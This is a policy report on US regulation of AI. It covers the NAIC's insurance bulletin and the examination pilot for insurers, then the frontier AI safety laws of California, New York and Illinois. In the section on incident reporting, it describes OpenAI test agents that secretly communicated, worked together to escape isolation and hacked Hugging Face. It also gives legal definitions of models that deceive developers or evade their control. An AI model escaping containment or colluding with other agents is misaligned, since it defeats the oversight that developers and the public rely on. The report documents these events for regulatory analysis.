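The NAIC adopted its first principles on AI in August 2020, based on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which 42 countries had adopted. The NAIC called for AI that is fair, accountable, lawful, transparent, safe and secure, and encouraged insurers to take active steps against proxy discrimination, in which an apparently neutral factor stands in for a protected characteristic such as race. An insurer that never asks about race might still discriminate by race if it relies on shopping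 habits that differ between racial groups.

A committee of 15 states, chaired by Maryland's commissioner, Kathleen Birrane, turned the principles into a bulletin in 2023. According to the NAIC's announcement, the committee presented a first draft on 29 June and took two rounds of public comments, which ended on 5 September and 6 November.

The second draft was firmer in some ways and looser in others. A marked-up version (NAIC, 2023) shows that insurers were "encouraged" to write a programme in the first draft and "expected" to in the second. The committee also added the notice to consumers. But it dropped a line under which the board itself would have adopted the programme, and it changed "should address" to "should consider addressing" in the list of governance topics for insurers.

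The committee also deleted its explanation for relying so heavily on governance. It had acknowledged in the first draft that insurers and regulators often lack reliable demographic data, which makes it hard to test directly for unfair discrimination. For example, an insurer that does not know its customers' race cannot simply compare how its model treats different racial groups. In the new draft, the committee encouraged testing without mentioning this difficulty, and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association objected to the change.

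The longest argument was over the word "bias", which the second draft defined as differential treatment that favours or disfavours a person, group or attribute. Insurers had a good reason to object, because differential treatment is how insurance pricing works. Charging more to insure a house with an old roof would be bias under this definition. Lindsey Klarkowski of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies told the committee that the term would stop insurers from pricing by lawful risk factors. ACLI and a health insurers' group wanted the NAIC to use "unfair discrimination" instead, a term that insurance law already uses.

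The committee removed the definition of "bias" from the bulletin. Sidley's *Insurance Update* (2024) explains that the industry had complained about a term no legislature had defined. The final bulletin still calls for "bias analysis and minimization."

At the committee's last debate, on 1 December, Klarkowski again asked it to remove the word "bias". Birny Birnbaum, who runs the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, suggested replacing all five uses of the word with "unfair discrimination". *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* (Hilton, 2023) reports that this made the regulators uncomfortable, though it was close to what ACLI had requested a month earlier. Doug Ommen of Iowa preferred to delete "bias" because "we don't really have agreement on what it is". He also doubted that regulators were ready to identify some of AI's unintended effects.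 The committee sent the text on unchanged, with Iowa abstaining.

The regulators' real disagreement, which the bulletin does not settle, was probably about those unintended effects. If Prairie's model flags a larger share of claims from mostly Black neighbourhoods, some commissioners would want Prairie to justify or fix the difference even if it was unintended. Others would ask only whether the score predicts fraud.

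### Which states have adopted it

By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to the NAIC (2026). Alaska was first, in February 2024. Iowa issued its version in November 2024, eleven months after abstaining from the vote on it.

| Period | New adoptions |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 states and the District of Columbia |
| 2025 | Delaware, New Jersey, Wisconsin and Hawaii |
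| January to April 2026 | None |

RegEd's *Insurance Regulatory Roundup* (2026) reported that Puerto Rico followed on 11 June 2026 with a ruling letter in line with the bulletin. In August, S&P Global (2026) still gave the total as "at least half" of the states.

States have adopted the bulletin quickly by the NAIC's standards, probably because no legislature had to vote and the text left out the question that most divided the commissioners. The NAIC's count of adoptions does not show whether each state kept the whole text, although the first 13 jurisdictions to adopt it made few or no changes.

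California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance. Texas issued its bulletin in 2020 and California in 2022, before the NAIC wrote its own. In May 2026, 22 other states had neither the NAIC's text nor a listed alternative. One of them was Florida, whose commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, now chairs the committee that drafted the NAIC bulletin. Existing insurance law still applies to AI in those states, but their regulators have given insurers less notice of what to expect in an examination.

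### What Colorado and New York want insurers to test

#### Colorado

A 2021 Colorado law bans unfair discrimination by race, sex, disability and other characteristics in any insurance practice, including claims. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers’ use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021) cover algorithms that use outside data such as credit scores, shopping habits and court records. Using such an algorithm is unfair if the result is disproportionately negative for a protected group and goes beyond what the group's losses and costs reasonably explain.

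Suppose an algorithm raises one racial group's average car premium by 15 per cent, but the group's claims cost only 10 per cent more. The unexplained difference might be unfair discrimination. The NAIC avoided saying whether a disproportionate result can be illegal if the insurer did not intend it, but under this definition it can.

The commissioner turned part of the law into a binding regulation for life insurers in November 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended it to private car insurance and health plans from 15 October 2025. Insurers that use outside data must have board oversight, an inventory of their models and a process for handling complaints. Each year, an officer must sign a report attesting that the company complies, or the company must submit a plan to come into compliance. If an insurer breaks the rules, Colorado can fine it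 or take away its licence.

The regulation also requires insurers to test for racial discrimination, but only by methods that the Colorado Division of Insurance sets, and it has not set any. A draft rule would have had life insurers estimate applicants' race and ethnicity from their names and locations (Troutman Pepper, 2023), but the Division never adopted it. The Division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing these tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the Division reissued the bulletin in June 2026 to excuse car and health insurers as well, until it adopts testing rules.

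Five years after Colorado passed the country's first law of this kind, its insurers must document how they govern their algorithms but still have no official test to run.

#### New York

New York's Department of Financial Services took a different approach in a circular letter of 11 July 2024. The letter explains what the department expects under existing law, and covers only underwriting (deciding whom to insure) and pricing. *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024) describes tests that an insurer should run before using an AI system, regularly afterwards, and whenever it makes a significant change.

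Suppose Prairie wants to use shopping habits to help set home-insurance prices in New York. It would first check whether similar customers in different protected groups pay different amounts. If Black homeowners paid 12 per cent more than similar white homeowners, Prairie would need a legitimate and lawful reason. Without one, it would have to change the system and test it again.

Even if Prairie has a good reason to use shopping habits, such as evidence that they predict claims, it should search for a less discriminatory method and document the search. If roof age met its needs reasonably well and cut the gap to 4 per cent, Prairie should switch and start the tests again. If it found no better method, it could keep using shopping habits but should repeat the search at least once a year.

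New York lets insurers choose their own statistical measures and sets no threshold for an unacceptable gap. It doesn't expect them to collect extra data about their customers, and the numerical tests apply only where an insurer can reasonably estimate who belongs to a protected group. These choices allowed New York to avoid the problem that has held up Colorado, but they also mean that two insurers with similar results can reach different conclusions about whether their models are fair.

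| | NAIC bulletin | Colorado | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Guidance | Binding regulation | Guidance |
| Insurers covered | All licensed insurers | Individual life, private car and health plans | All authorised insurers |
| Activities covered | All, including claims | All, including claims | Underwriting and pricing |
| Tests for unfair discrimination | Encouraged, with no set method | Required for race, but no method adopted yet | Expected before use and regularly afterwards |
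| Covers Prairie's fraud model? | Yes | No, because it scores home-insurance claims | No, because it scores claims |

Prairie's fraud model falls outside Colorado's regulation and New York's circular letter, so neither would require Prairie to test it. Colorado's statute would still forbid Prairie to discriminate unfairly when it handles claims, and New York's ordinary insurance laws would also apply. The NAIC's bulletin covers the model but is less demanding than the regulation or the circular letter.

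### Does the bulletin only say "obey the law"?

Birnbaum thinks the NAIC wasted years on the bulletin. He told Hilton (2025), in *Switching Sides*, that the bulletin's key message to insurers was to "obey the law" but that it did not tell them how. He wanted the NAIC to address proxy discrimination, which its own principles had mentioned in 2020. Hennosy, a former NAIC employee, is even harsher in *NAIC produces Model Bulletin for Artificial Intelligence*, and suggests replacing "model" in the association's titles with "pretend" because its texts have no force of their own.

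Birrane, who has since left office, replied that a bulletin covering proxy discrimination would never have passed, because regulators fundamentally disagreed about the concept. She and her colleagues therefore wrote a consensus document about governance. She also wanted to "put a stake in the ground" and show insurers and the federal government that the states were paying attention to AI.

Birnbaum is right about discrimination, because the bulletin does not define bias or give insurers a test for whether their models treat racial groups fairly. But his criticism is too broad, since the bulletin does give fairly specific advice on keeping records, checking vendors and preparing for an examination. Hennosy is right that the NAIC's own text has no legal force, but the state laws behind it are binding.

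Birrane's account of the politics is believable. Iowa would not vote even for the compromise, and Colorado has struggled to write a test even though its statute requires one. New York's letter shows that a regulator can ask for much more without new legislation, but New York did not need other states to agree.

Birnbaum also pointed out that Birrane came to the commissioner's job from the law firm DLA Piper, where she now leads the insurance regulatory practice. Birrane rejects any suggestion that she took the job to help her career, and says she stayed two years longer than planned because she cared about the work. The drafting record only partly supports critics who think the industry got what it wanted. Insurers defeated the definition of bias, but they failed to remove the word itself, strike the notice to consumers, or exclude traditional actuarial models.

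Birrane has called the bulletin "not the last word, just the next word". In 2026 the NAIC ran a 12-state test of a supplement for examining insurers' AI, but as of August it had not adopted a model law on the subject.

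## How do regulators check insurers' use of AI?

The NAIC's 2023 bulletin listed the documents on AI that an examiner might request from an insurer, but gave examiners no standard set of questions. Twelve states began testing one in March 2026. The NAIC has since renamed it from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Examiners use it alongside the handbooks they already follow, and it creates no new duties for insurers.

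### The four sets of questions

Version 5.0 of the supplement, in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), has four questionnaires, called exhibits. Prairie Casualty's purchased fraud model shows how they fit together:

| Exhibit | What the regulator collects | What Prairie would report |
|---|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each part of the business, and a list of models | One model in fraud detection that affects customers directly |
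| B | The insurer's written programme for managing AI | Who runs the programme, and the pages that cover testing, vendors and complaints |
| C | Details of high-risk models | The model's version, vendor, known limits and last test date, and whether Prairie can change it |
| D | The data behind a model | Prairie's own claims records, plus any data from outside suppliers |

Exhibit A covers twelve named activities, from marketing to reinsurance. An insurer gives separate counts of the models that directly affect consumers and those that could materially affect its finances. If the answers show that the insurer uses little AI, or uses it only for low-risk work, the regulator can stop there.

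Exhibit B has two versions, a checklist and a longer set of open-ended questions. In the longer version, regulators ask whether a human reviews decisions that affect consumers, whether the people who test a model are independent of those who built it, and whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced the system. Exhibit D lists 24 types of data, including voice analysis, facial recognition and social media.

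Insurers set their own criteria for which models are high-risk enough for Exhibit C, so Prairie could rate its fraud model as moderate and leave it out of the exhibit. Version 5.0 partly guards against this because regulators now explicitly request an inventory of models, with the insurer's rating of each model's risk before any safeguards. An examiner who saw a low rating for a model that delays payments to customers could ask for the details anyway, but only if the insurer had included that model in the inventory.

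### How the pilot worked

The twelve states were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Wisconsin's commissioner, Nathan Houdek, chaired the working group in charge.

Each state chose insurers based in that state and usually spoke to them before sending questions. According to NAIC minutes from March, most states picked between one and ten insurers, while two picked more than ten. They chose more life and property-and-casualty insurers than health insurers. Because the states did not choose insurers at random, the results may not represent the industry.

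Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) warned insurers that participation could be mandatory. It also noted that states planned to rely on their examination powers to keep insurers' answers confidential.

Regulators from the twelve states met almost every week to compare experiences and receive training in data science and AI governance. If a company belonged to a group, the regulators coordinated their questions and told states outside the pilot that the company was taking part. Some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent a separate questionnaire. According to NAIC (2026), a few states had still not sent their questions in June because they were waiting for an examination to begin. This flexibility let states test the supplement in their normal work, but it makes their results harder to compare.

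The lessons regulators reported in June were more about the questionnaire than about insurers' AI. They found that some questions and definitions were unclear, and that AI use varied widely between companies and lines of business. Companies could comment through a survey open until 30 September.

### What insurers objected to

Insurers' trade groups had criticised the project heavily before it began, as Hilton reported in December 2025. Much of the argument since then has been about which models should count as AI.

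ACLI, the life insurers' trade body, wanted to exclude generalized linear models (GLMs), a standard statistical method for pricing insurance. A GLM for car insurance might start with a premium of $1,000 and multiply it by 1.5 for a young driver and by 0.9 for a safe car to get $1,350. ACLI argued in a July letter that such models are transparent and that regulators already understand and oversee them. It cited the European Union's insurance supervisor, which had concluded that the models' risks come mainly from how companies govern and use them.

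The NAIC kept GLMs in the supplement because they can still discriminate unfairly. That seems right, since even a formula that anyone can read may include a ZIP code that stands in for race. But ACLI's concern about the paperwork was also reasonable. In version 5.0, insurers count GLMs separately, so a regulator can see that a company uses nothing more complicated and decide not to examine it further. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the NAIC as broadening the pilot's scope in September.

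ACLI also asked the NAIC in February to leave out systems that only "augment" a human decision. Prairie's fraud model informs investigators, who make the final decision, so it could have been left out of the count even though its scores determine which customers wait for their money. Houdek refused, saying that the scope was deliberately broad and might narrow after the pilot, according to NAIC minutes.

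The NAIC accepted some of the industry's other requests:

| What ACLI wanted | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| A definition of "AI model" | Added |
| No questions about AI in legal work or services for insurance agents | Removed both from the list of activities |
| One submission for several states | Regulators may accept an earlier answer if it is still current |
| Separate questions for financial and market conduct examinations | One set for both, which regulators can tailor |
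| No Exhibit D | Kept |

Insurers therefore got clearer definitions and somewhat less duplication, while regulators kept most of the scope they wanted.

The NAIC planned 30 days of public comment on version 5.0 in September and 14 days on version 6.0 in October. It intended to consider adopting a seventh version at its autumn meeting, which NAIC's *Events & Meetings* listed for 14–17 November in Dallas.

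### Can a questionnaire show that the controls work?

Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told the working group in August that two companies can have the same AI policy but govern AI very differently in practice. When Imsirovic asks insurers how they control AI, the most consistent answer is that a human is "in the loop". Most insurers say this in conversation, but Imsirovic has not seen much documentation to support it.

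Imsirovic suggested asking for evidence of what happened when something went wrong. Prairie could show that an investigator once overruled the fraud score, or that the company raised the threshold after finding too many false alarms. A monitoring dashboard that never leads to a change is weak evidence. The supplement covers testing and monitoring, but an insurer can answer many of its questions by describing its procedures. Examiners would need to check a sample of real decisions to know whether staff follow those procedures.

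The problem is harder with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person approving each one. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, compared a chatbot that gives a customer wrong information with an agent that permanently deletes an insurer's claims records to save storage space. Staff can correct the wrong information, but the company might never recover from losing the records. Imsirovic wanted insurers to log what agents do, limit their permissions, and be able to stop them and return to a safe state. Most of the insurers' agents that Imsirovic had seen were still in early tests or doing low-stakes work, so regulators have some time to develop these checks.

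They will also need staff who can use them. Dorothy Andrews of the NAIC told regulators in March that good oversight depends on having enough people with the expertise to review insurers' reports, follow up on risks and enforce consequences.

### Vendors that insurance regulators do not license

Insurance regulators come closest to supervising AI developers when an insurer buys its models or data from another company. Their power over that company is mostly indirect. Iowa can question Prairie about the vendor of its fraud model, and can hold Prairie responsible if the model causes it to break the law. When Iowa examines Prairie, it might also be able to subpoena the vendor's staff and question them under oath. But the vendor has no insurance licence for Iowa to revoke, and Iowa's authority to examine Prairie would probably not let it order the vendor to fix the model for other customers.

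Regulators therefore rely heavily on what insurers can find out. They use the supplement to ask who built each high-risk model, whether the insurer can modify it, and how the insurer tests vendor models. Contracts can give insurers the right to test a model and to be told about important updates, but Imsirovic said these terms can be much harder to obtain than internal controls.

These questions could cover general-purpose models from frontier developers. Dave Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association worried in February that the definition of "externally trained models" was broad enough to include them, and asked the NAIC to exclude "foundational" generative AI. Version 5.0 still defines the term to include pre-trained models from third parties, without that exclusion. An insurer that built a claims assistant on a frontier model might therefore have to answer questions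 about the model. The insurer would probably know little about how the developer had trained it, and the supplement would not require the developer to tell them.

Regulators who supervise AI through individual insurers can also miss a problem that the insurers share. Suppose forty insurers use the same model to assess photographs of hail damage, and an update makes it reject more honest claims. Each insurer might notice only a small rise in complaints, and its home state might see nothing unusual. Imsirovic warned that one weakness at a common provider could affect many companies at once.

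A separate NAIC working group is developing a framework for vendors of data and models. The group met on 23 March to discuss possible revisions (Silverstein, 2026), and the NAIC has since called the proposal a registration framework. Regulators could use a register to see which insurers depend on the same vendor and whom to contact when a model fails. But a state would probably need a new statute to penalise a vendor that refused to register, because the laws the bulletin relies on mainly govern insurers.

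Regulators with full access to a vendor still could not tell how safely an insurer uses the vendor's model. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which frontier models attempted multi-step cyberattacks. Raising the limit on computation from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text a model processes, improved performance by 59 per cent without retraining. An insurer could also change a system's risks by giving the same model more time, better tools or wider permissions. Regulators of frontier developers would face the same problem, since they would examine a model before knowing everything its customers might do with it.

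### Should there be a model law on AI?

A model law could give regulators the direct power over vendors that they now lack and set binding requirements for insurers, at least in states that enacted it. In 2025, the NAIC's working group discussed what to do about a model law and heard about a competing proposal from NCOIL, an organisation of state legislators, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025).

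Michael Conway, Colorado's insurance commissioner, has argued that other regulators will act if insurance regulators don't. Insurers could then face AI rules from officials who know little about insurance. In 2025, Doug Ommen, Iowa's commissioner and a vice-chair of the working group, called a model law premature.

Colorado's 2026 AI statute includes an exemption for insurance, where the state already had a law on algorithms and outside data. This gives some support to Conway's argument, because a legislature has less reason to apply general AI rules to insurers when the insurance regulator already has specific ones. But Colorado is only one example, and it still hasn't adopted the official tests for discrimination that its insurance law calls for.

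Ommen had a good case in 2025 because the pilot had not started and commissioners still disagreed about whether unintentional discrimination should be illegal. A model law that avoided that question would have added little to the bulletin's advice on governance, and one that answered it might not have won the necessary two-thirds vote.

The case for waiting, especially on vendors, is weaker now that regulators have tested the supplement. Even without a shared definition of bias, commissioners could agree that a company selling models to insurers should register and answer regulators' questions. A law requiring this would still take years to spread across the states, even if the NAIC made it a condition of accreditation.

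### Federal attempts to stop state AI rules

While the NAIC debated new rules, the US House passed a ten-year block on state AI regulation, which the NAIC opposed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the block.

President Donald Trump tried a different method that December with Executive Order 14365. Shana Oppenheim of the NAIC told regulators in March that the order directed the US Department of Justice to set up a task force to handle lawsuits over state AI laws. It also instructed federal agencies to consider whether they could use discretionary funding to discourage some kinds of state regulation.

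An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so its effect depends largely on what the task force could argue in court. If the task force claimed that a state's AI rules for insurers burdened interstate commerce, the state could reply that Congress consented to state insurance regulation in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. The act protects states less against the loss of federal money, because a state can keep its legal authority and still decide that using it costs too much.

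The White House followed the order with recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026. It favoured broad preemption of state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but wanted to preserve general fraud and consumer protection laws. It also preferred relying on existing regulators for each industry to creating a new federal regulator. This approach would probably leave insurance commissioners much of their authority over how insurers use AI.

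The White House wanted to bar states from regulating the development of AI models and from holding developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully, which could cause more trouble for the NAIC's plans for vendors. Requiring Prairie to test its fraud model would regulate an insurer, but requiring the vendor to change how it trains the model might count as regulating development. The vendor could also argue that, because it isn't in the business of insurance, the McCarran-Ferguson Act doesn't apply.

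These recommendations have no legal force. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Congress had stalled by June and that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

### How quickly have insurance regulators moved?

It took the NAIC more than five and a half years to get from general principles on AI to a multistate test of how to examine it:

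| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | The NAIC adopts principles on AI | |
| December 2023 | It adopts the model bulletin | 3 years 4 months |
| March 2026 | Twelve states begin the pilot | 2 years 3 months |
| November 2026 | The NAIC's planned date for considering the final supplement | 8 months |

The technology changed a great deal in that time. The NAIC adopted its principles more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and it didn't add a definition of AI agents to the supplement until version 5.0.

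The pilot moved much faster than the earlier steps, the slowest of which was deciding what regulators wanted from insurers. Regulators tried out the questions, collected complaints and produced a substantial revision in about six months. They could do this because they already had the power to examine insurers and did not need new legislation.

Some pilot states are already considering further rules of their own. In November California began a survey of insurers' use of AI, including the role of vendors, to help it decide whether consumers need more protection. Answers are due on 30 December, two weeks after a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026). Insurers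 there would also need a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI. If the two states settle on different requirements, national insurers will have to meet both, whatever the NAIC decides about its common questionnaire.

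## What have states built to oversee frontier AI?

Insurance commissioners can question the companies that sell AI models to insurers, but they cannot license those companies or tell them how to build their models. California, New York and Illinois now regulate the largest AI developers directly. Their laws rely mostly on disclosure. A developer writes and publishes its own safety rules and reports serious safety incidents to the state. New York has done the most to create a regulator, and it put the new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers.

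California was the first state to pass a law specifically on the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois law's main duties begin a year later.

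### Which companies and dangers the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final RAISE Act, use almost identical definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

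The count of operations includes later training. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the laws apply. Illinois closely follows these definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

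- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used a model in 200 separate frauds that cost $10 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold.

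Developers must report "critical safety incidents", a term that covers only four kinds of event. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, if this leads to death or injury. The second is harm caused when a catastrophic risk materialises. The third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This fourth kind does not require an injury, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

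A thief could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without triggering a report if nobody had yet been hurt. That seems a serious gap, because the state would want to know about the theft before the thief used the model to make a weapon.

An incident in July 2026 shows how uncertain the fourth category is. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents, mostly running on an unreleased model, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to stay isolated, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. If nobody was injured and the damage was below $1 billion, the hack could qualify only under the fourth category, as deception of the developer. OpenAI could argue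 that the agents exploited a flaw without deceiving anyone, and a regulator could reply that they had secretly defeated OpenAI's controls.

### What developers must publish and report

Larkfield AI, a hypothetical developer in San Francisco, has $2 billion in annual revenue and customers in every state. It must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, secures the weights, responds to incidents and uses outside evaluators. It must follow this framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days.

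Larkfield must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, describing the model's intended uses and summarising Larkfield's assessments of catastrophic risk. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Larkfield can remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must keep the full text for five years.

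These duties depend heavily on what Larkfield chooses to promise. Risk-based capital rules set the same thresholds for every insurer of a given type, and a commissioner must act when an insurer falls below them. Larkfield sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If it promises to delay any model that fails a demanding test and then releases one anyway, it breaks the law, but a competitor that never promised to run the test would not break the law by releasing a similar model. The laws may therefore encourage developers to write vaguer or weaker frameworks, although outsiders have a chance to notice because the frameworks are published.

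Larkfield must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Regulators could then learn about dangerous models before the public can use them. Larkfield can choose another reasonable schedule in California by notifying the state in writing, but in New York the state's office has to agree to the change.

The largest differences between the laws are in reporting deadlines, audits and penalties:

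| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
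| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| State's first yearly report | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the state's reporting deadlines, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties, which only the Attorney General can pursue. According to *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), a summary by the government technology supplier Carahsoft, Illinois developers have until 2028 to publish their frameworks and begin sending quarterly summaries.

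If Larkfield discovers a critical safety incident at noon on 1 February 2027, it must tell New York by noon on 4 February. It has until 16 February to tell California, where it is based. All three states have a 24-hour deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California and New York, though, that warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police, which may not be the agency that oversees AI developers.

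#### Audits and whistleblowers

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. A developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law also covers the auditor's access to information and the publication of results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). An audit could reveal that Larkfield skipped a test it had promised to run. It would be less useful if Larkfield's framework never promised the test, because a compliance audit does not establish that the developer's rules are good enough.

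California relies more on employees to report risks. A frontier developer may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reasonably reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. For these protections, California defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, to include the theft of model weights that leads to property damage. New York's RAISE Act has no similar section, but the state's Attorney General runs a portal for whistleblowers in the technology industry.

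#### Penalties

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty would be 0.05 per cent of Larkfield's annual revenue, and $3 million would be 0.15 per cent. A developer might worry more about the bad publicity. In California and New York, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents, but these provisions set no fine for failing to do so.

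### New York's oversight office

New York's regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. It reports to the superintendent of financial services, whose department already handles companies' confidential files and supervises firms based outside New York. But insurance examiners know little about testing AI models, so DIGIT will need to hire its own specialists.

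#### Registration and the levy

Larkfield may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the office's costs. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the statement to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and three people officials can contact. Larkfield must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or someone else acquires the model. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

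The RAISE Act requires Larkfield, if it is privately held, to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50 per cent or more. Insurance regulators can examine people who want to buy an insurer before a sale goes ahead, but the Act gives DIGIT no say in who owns a developer.

The disclosure statement somewhat resembles an insurer's certificate of authority, since both are conditions of doing business in the state. But an insurer must satisfy the regulator before receiving its certificate, and the regulator can later revoke it. The RAISE Act does not expressly allow DIGIT to reject a complete statement because a developer's models are unsafe. If Larkfield failed to file, DIGIT could hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, in addition to any unpaid levy.

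The levy must cover all direct and indirect costs of administering the law. Large developers pay "pro rata" shares, but the statute does not specify how to calculate them. If DIGIT cost $6 million a year and four developers registered, equal shares would be $1.5 million each. If shares were instead proportional to revenue, and Larkfield earned 5 per cent of the group's total, it would pay $300,000.

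Insurance charges often depend more clearly on the company's size or the work involved. The NAIC's filing fee rises with an insurer's premiums up to a cap, and Prairie Casualty pays the cost of Iowa's examinations. Both systems charge companies instead of taxpayers. But because so few developers will share DIGIT's costs, each would notice the increase if the office hired twenty engineers, and might lobby against further hiring.

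#### The power to make rules

DIGIT can add to developers' duties without going back to the legislature. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* lets it adopt rules to carry out the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements. For example, it could ask Larkfield for more information after an incident, or require it to send its framework directly to the office. California's law gives its emergency office a much narrower power, to recognise federal rules on reporting incidents.

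This may prove to be the most important difference between the two states, because AI changes faster than most legislatures can act. But DIGIT's power is limited. The statute refers to more reporting and publication, so a rule that banned a model or set a maximum acceptable risk would be much easier to challenge in court.

The RAISE Act also does not let DIGIT inspect a developer's offices, test its models or question its staff under oath. Unlike Iowa's insurance examiners, DIGIT would have to start with what Larkfield chose to tell it. The Attorney General would have to bring any lawsuit over a false statement or a missing report.

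#### What the office has done so far

DIGIT is new. In September, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that Hochul also said the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI.

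DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. Neither the law nor the state's announcement names the covered companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), but Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic will have to register. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

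Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reported that in December a New York regulator also began asking financial companies and AI developers about AI agents that deal with consumers. This inquiry is closer to ordinary financial supervision than to oversight of the catastrophes the RAISE Act covers. Developers do not have to report incidents to DIGIT until January, so its main work has not begun.

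### How the states came to share a text

California, New York and Illinois adopted similar laws in a little over nine months, without an organisation like the NAIC to draft them. Governor Newsom called California's SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, and New York and Illinois based their laws on its text.

The New York legislature's original 2025 bill would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and required developers to review their safety practices every year, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It would also have let the Attorney General see the full version of each company's safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

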